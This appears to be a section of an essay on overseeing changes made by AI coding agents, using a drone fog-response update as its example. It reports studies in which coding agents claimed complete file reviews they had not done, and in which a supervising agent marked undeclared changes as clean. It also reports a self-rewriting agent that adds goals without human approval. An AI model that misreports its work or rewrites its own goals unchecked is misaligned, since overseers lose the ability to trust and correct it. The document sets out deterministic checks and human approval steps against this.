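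Across nine features in seven projects that Abdo and Brom ran themselves, the supervising agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work in only four of those cases. It recorded some other undeclared changes as clean, or added them to a new inventory. The agents doing the tasks mostly kept to their files. The weak point was the supervisor, which ran the check, judged the result and decided whether the rule applied. Abdo and Brom also describe a workflow for scientific software in which a loop ran for 67 rounds when its limit of 30 was stated only in the instructions. Ordinary program code should count the rounds and compare the files, because it can't reinterpret the rule.

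When the work is finished, many people see only the agent's report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real projects against the agents' activity records and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate collection of claims that agents had admitted were wrong, 69.3% overstated success. One agent reported that it had fixed missing database tables, but its new code discarded every command that would have created them. Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with such a claim.

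*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, as agents on a task that was easy to verify, reviewing every file in a folder. It counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one distinctive line of it.

| Result | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% |
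| It skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| It skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

More than half of all reports were therefore misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. These figures come from long review tasks, so the 37% from real projects is the better guide to the error rate in everyday work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found inaccurate reports in 22.58% of the episodes in which developers objected to something. Such episodes became rarer over time, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew.

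Progress reports are easier to check than a model's account of its own reasoning, because the commands and their results are on record. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with this record. On 419 of the real reports, it scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to look for false claims.

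Change logs often leave out the reasons for changes. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, agents had drafted most of the archived change records, which describe what changed more often than why. Old records also pile up in the folders that agents read, where an agent can mistake an abandoned goal for a current one. Keeping one current specification for the agent and a separate history for people avoids this mistake.

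### Describe the change itself

A log in free text can leave out a deletion without anyone noticing. DarTwin, a notation for changes to digital twins, makes deletions explicit. A digital twin is a software counterpart of a physical object that exchanges data with it in both directions. Haugen, Klikovits and colleagues (2025), in *DarTwin made precise by SysMLv2*, define DarTwin in SysML v2, a standard language for describing engineered systems. They divide each change into three models:

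- The core contains everything that stays the same.
- "Before" adds what the change will remove.
- "After" adds what the change will introduce.

The core and "before" together describe the old system, and the core and "after" describe the new one. A modified element appears in both "before" and "after". One example is a one-tenth-scale laboratory model of a harbour crane. Engineers replace the twin that calculates the crane's movements with one that uses a different control method. The core holds the crane, its data connections and the goal that the load must not swing. "Before" holds the old twin and its link to that goal, and "after" holds the new twin and its link to the same goal. A reviewer can see that something still fulfils the goal.

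For the fog response, "before" would contain the descent to 20 metres. Reviewers would see that the change removes a rule and could ask why the rule existed. The early DarTwin examples had only added elements, and Haugen and colleagues noticed the need for removals when they made the notation precise.

The diagrams are not yet as reliable as the text. Haugen and colleagues tried three SysML v2 tools, which all accepted the written model but could not draw it as intended. One left out valid elements without a warning, so a person might approve a diagram that doesn't match the model. The three models also describe only what changes. A team would have to add the reason for each change, the test results and the name of the person who approved it.

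*Self-Evolving Software Agents* (Robol and Giorgini, 2026) shows why those additions matter when no developer starts the change. It describes a BDI agent, like Winikoff's office robot, and a separate module that uses a language model to rewrite the agent. The module starts when the agent perceives something that its knowledge and goals can't handle. It can then revise how the agent interprets information, add goals and write new code for actions. In a simulated delivery environment, the agent began with a text description and a few basic commands, discovered goals by itself and produced working behaviour.

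The agent keeps behaviour that works and discards what doesn't. Robol and Giorgini describe no log of discarded attempts and no point at which a person approves a new goal. Their prototype also had trouble carrying useful behaviour forward and staying robust as the environment became more complex. In a drone, an ability on the operator's list could stop working without the operator knowing. The module could instead write a "before" and "after" description in each cycle, and run the new code only once that description is in the shared record.

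### A procedure for each change

The following procedure combines these ideas. The fog response serves as the example, and the ground station, not the coding agent, runs the comparisons.

1. **Declare the change.** The coding agent lists what it will remove, add and leave alone, and which files it will touch. The developer who requested the change confirms the list.
2. **Record the reasons.** The developer writes one sentence on why the new response is better. The owner of the old rule writes one on why it existed. Here the chief pilot would remember the helicopter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise recommends giving every instruction an owner and a reason.
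3. **Compare.** A program checks the files that actually changed against the list.
4. **Test.** A separate program replays recorded fog flights and stores the raw results, including the number of tests that ran. The progress report links each claim to one of these results.
5. **Update the descriptions.** Each document stores a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the files it describes. When the files change, the code no longer matches, and the document's owner has to review it. For the fog response, these documents include the explanation templates and the training material.
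6. **Check understanding.** Operators watch new recordings and predict what the drone will do. The chief pilot confirms that their predictions are good enough.

Small changes that affect no rule, goal or authority can skip the second and sixth steps. Most users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read only parts of specifications, so if every change required a full reading, people would soon treat the procedure as a formality.

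Some mismatches should stop the change and put a question to a particular person.

| Mismatch | What the system does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| A file changed that was not on the list | Keeps the old version in service | To the developer: did you ask for this? |
| The change removes a rule with no recorded reason | Keeps the rule | To the rule's owner: what was it for? |
| A rule and the code disagree | Changes neither | To the rule's owner: which one is right? |
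| The report claims a test that is not on record, or no tests ran | Treats the test as not done and runs it | To the developer, if it fails: repair or abandon the change? |
| The drone and the ground station have different versions of the goals or authorities | Keeps the drone on the ground | To the chief pilot: which version applies? |
| Operators predict the new behaviour wrongly | Delays the change | To the chief pilot: more training or a simpler response? |
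| A folder has moved and nothing else differs | Corrects the description and logs it | None |

Stopping a change must not interrupt a drone's flight. The drone finishes its mission with the version it took off with, and the new version takes effect only after the drone lands.

The system should also avoid stopping for changes that an operator has requested. Many of the undeclared changes that Abdo and Brom's supervising agent recorded came from requests that Abdo and Brom had made while the agents were working. When an operator asks for something extra, the software should add the request to the list of declared changes, with the operator's name, before the agent acts on it. Otherwise most alarms will be about changes that somebody wanted, and people will start to approve them without looking.
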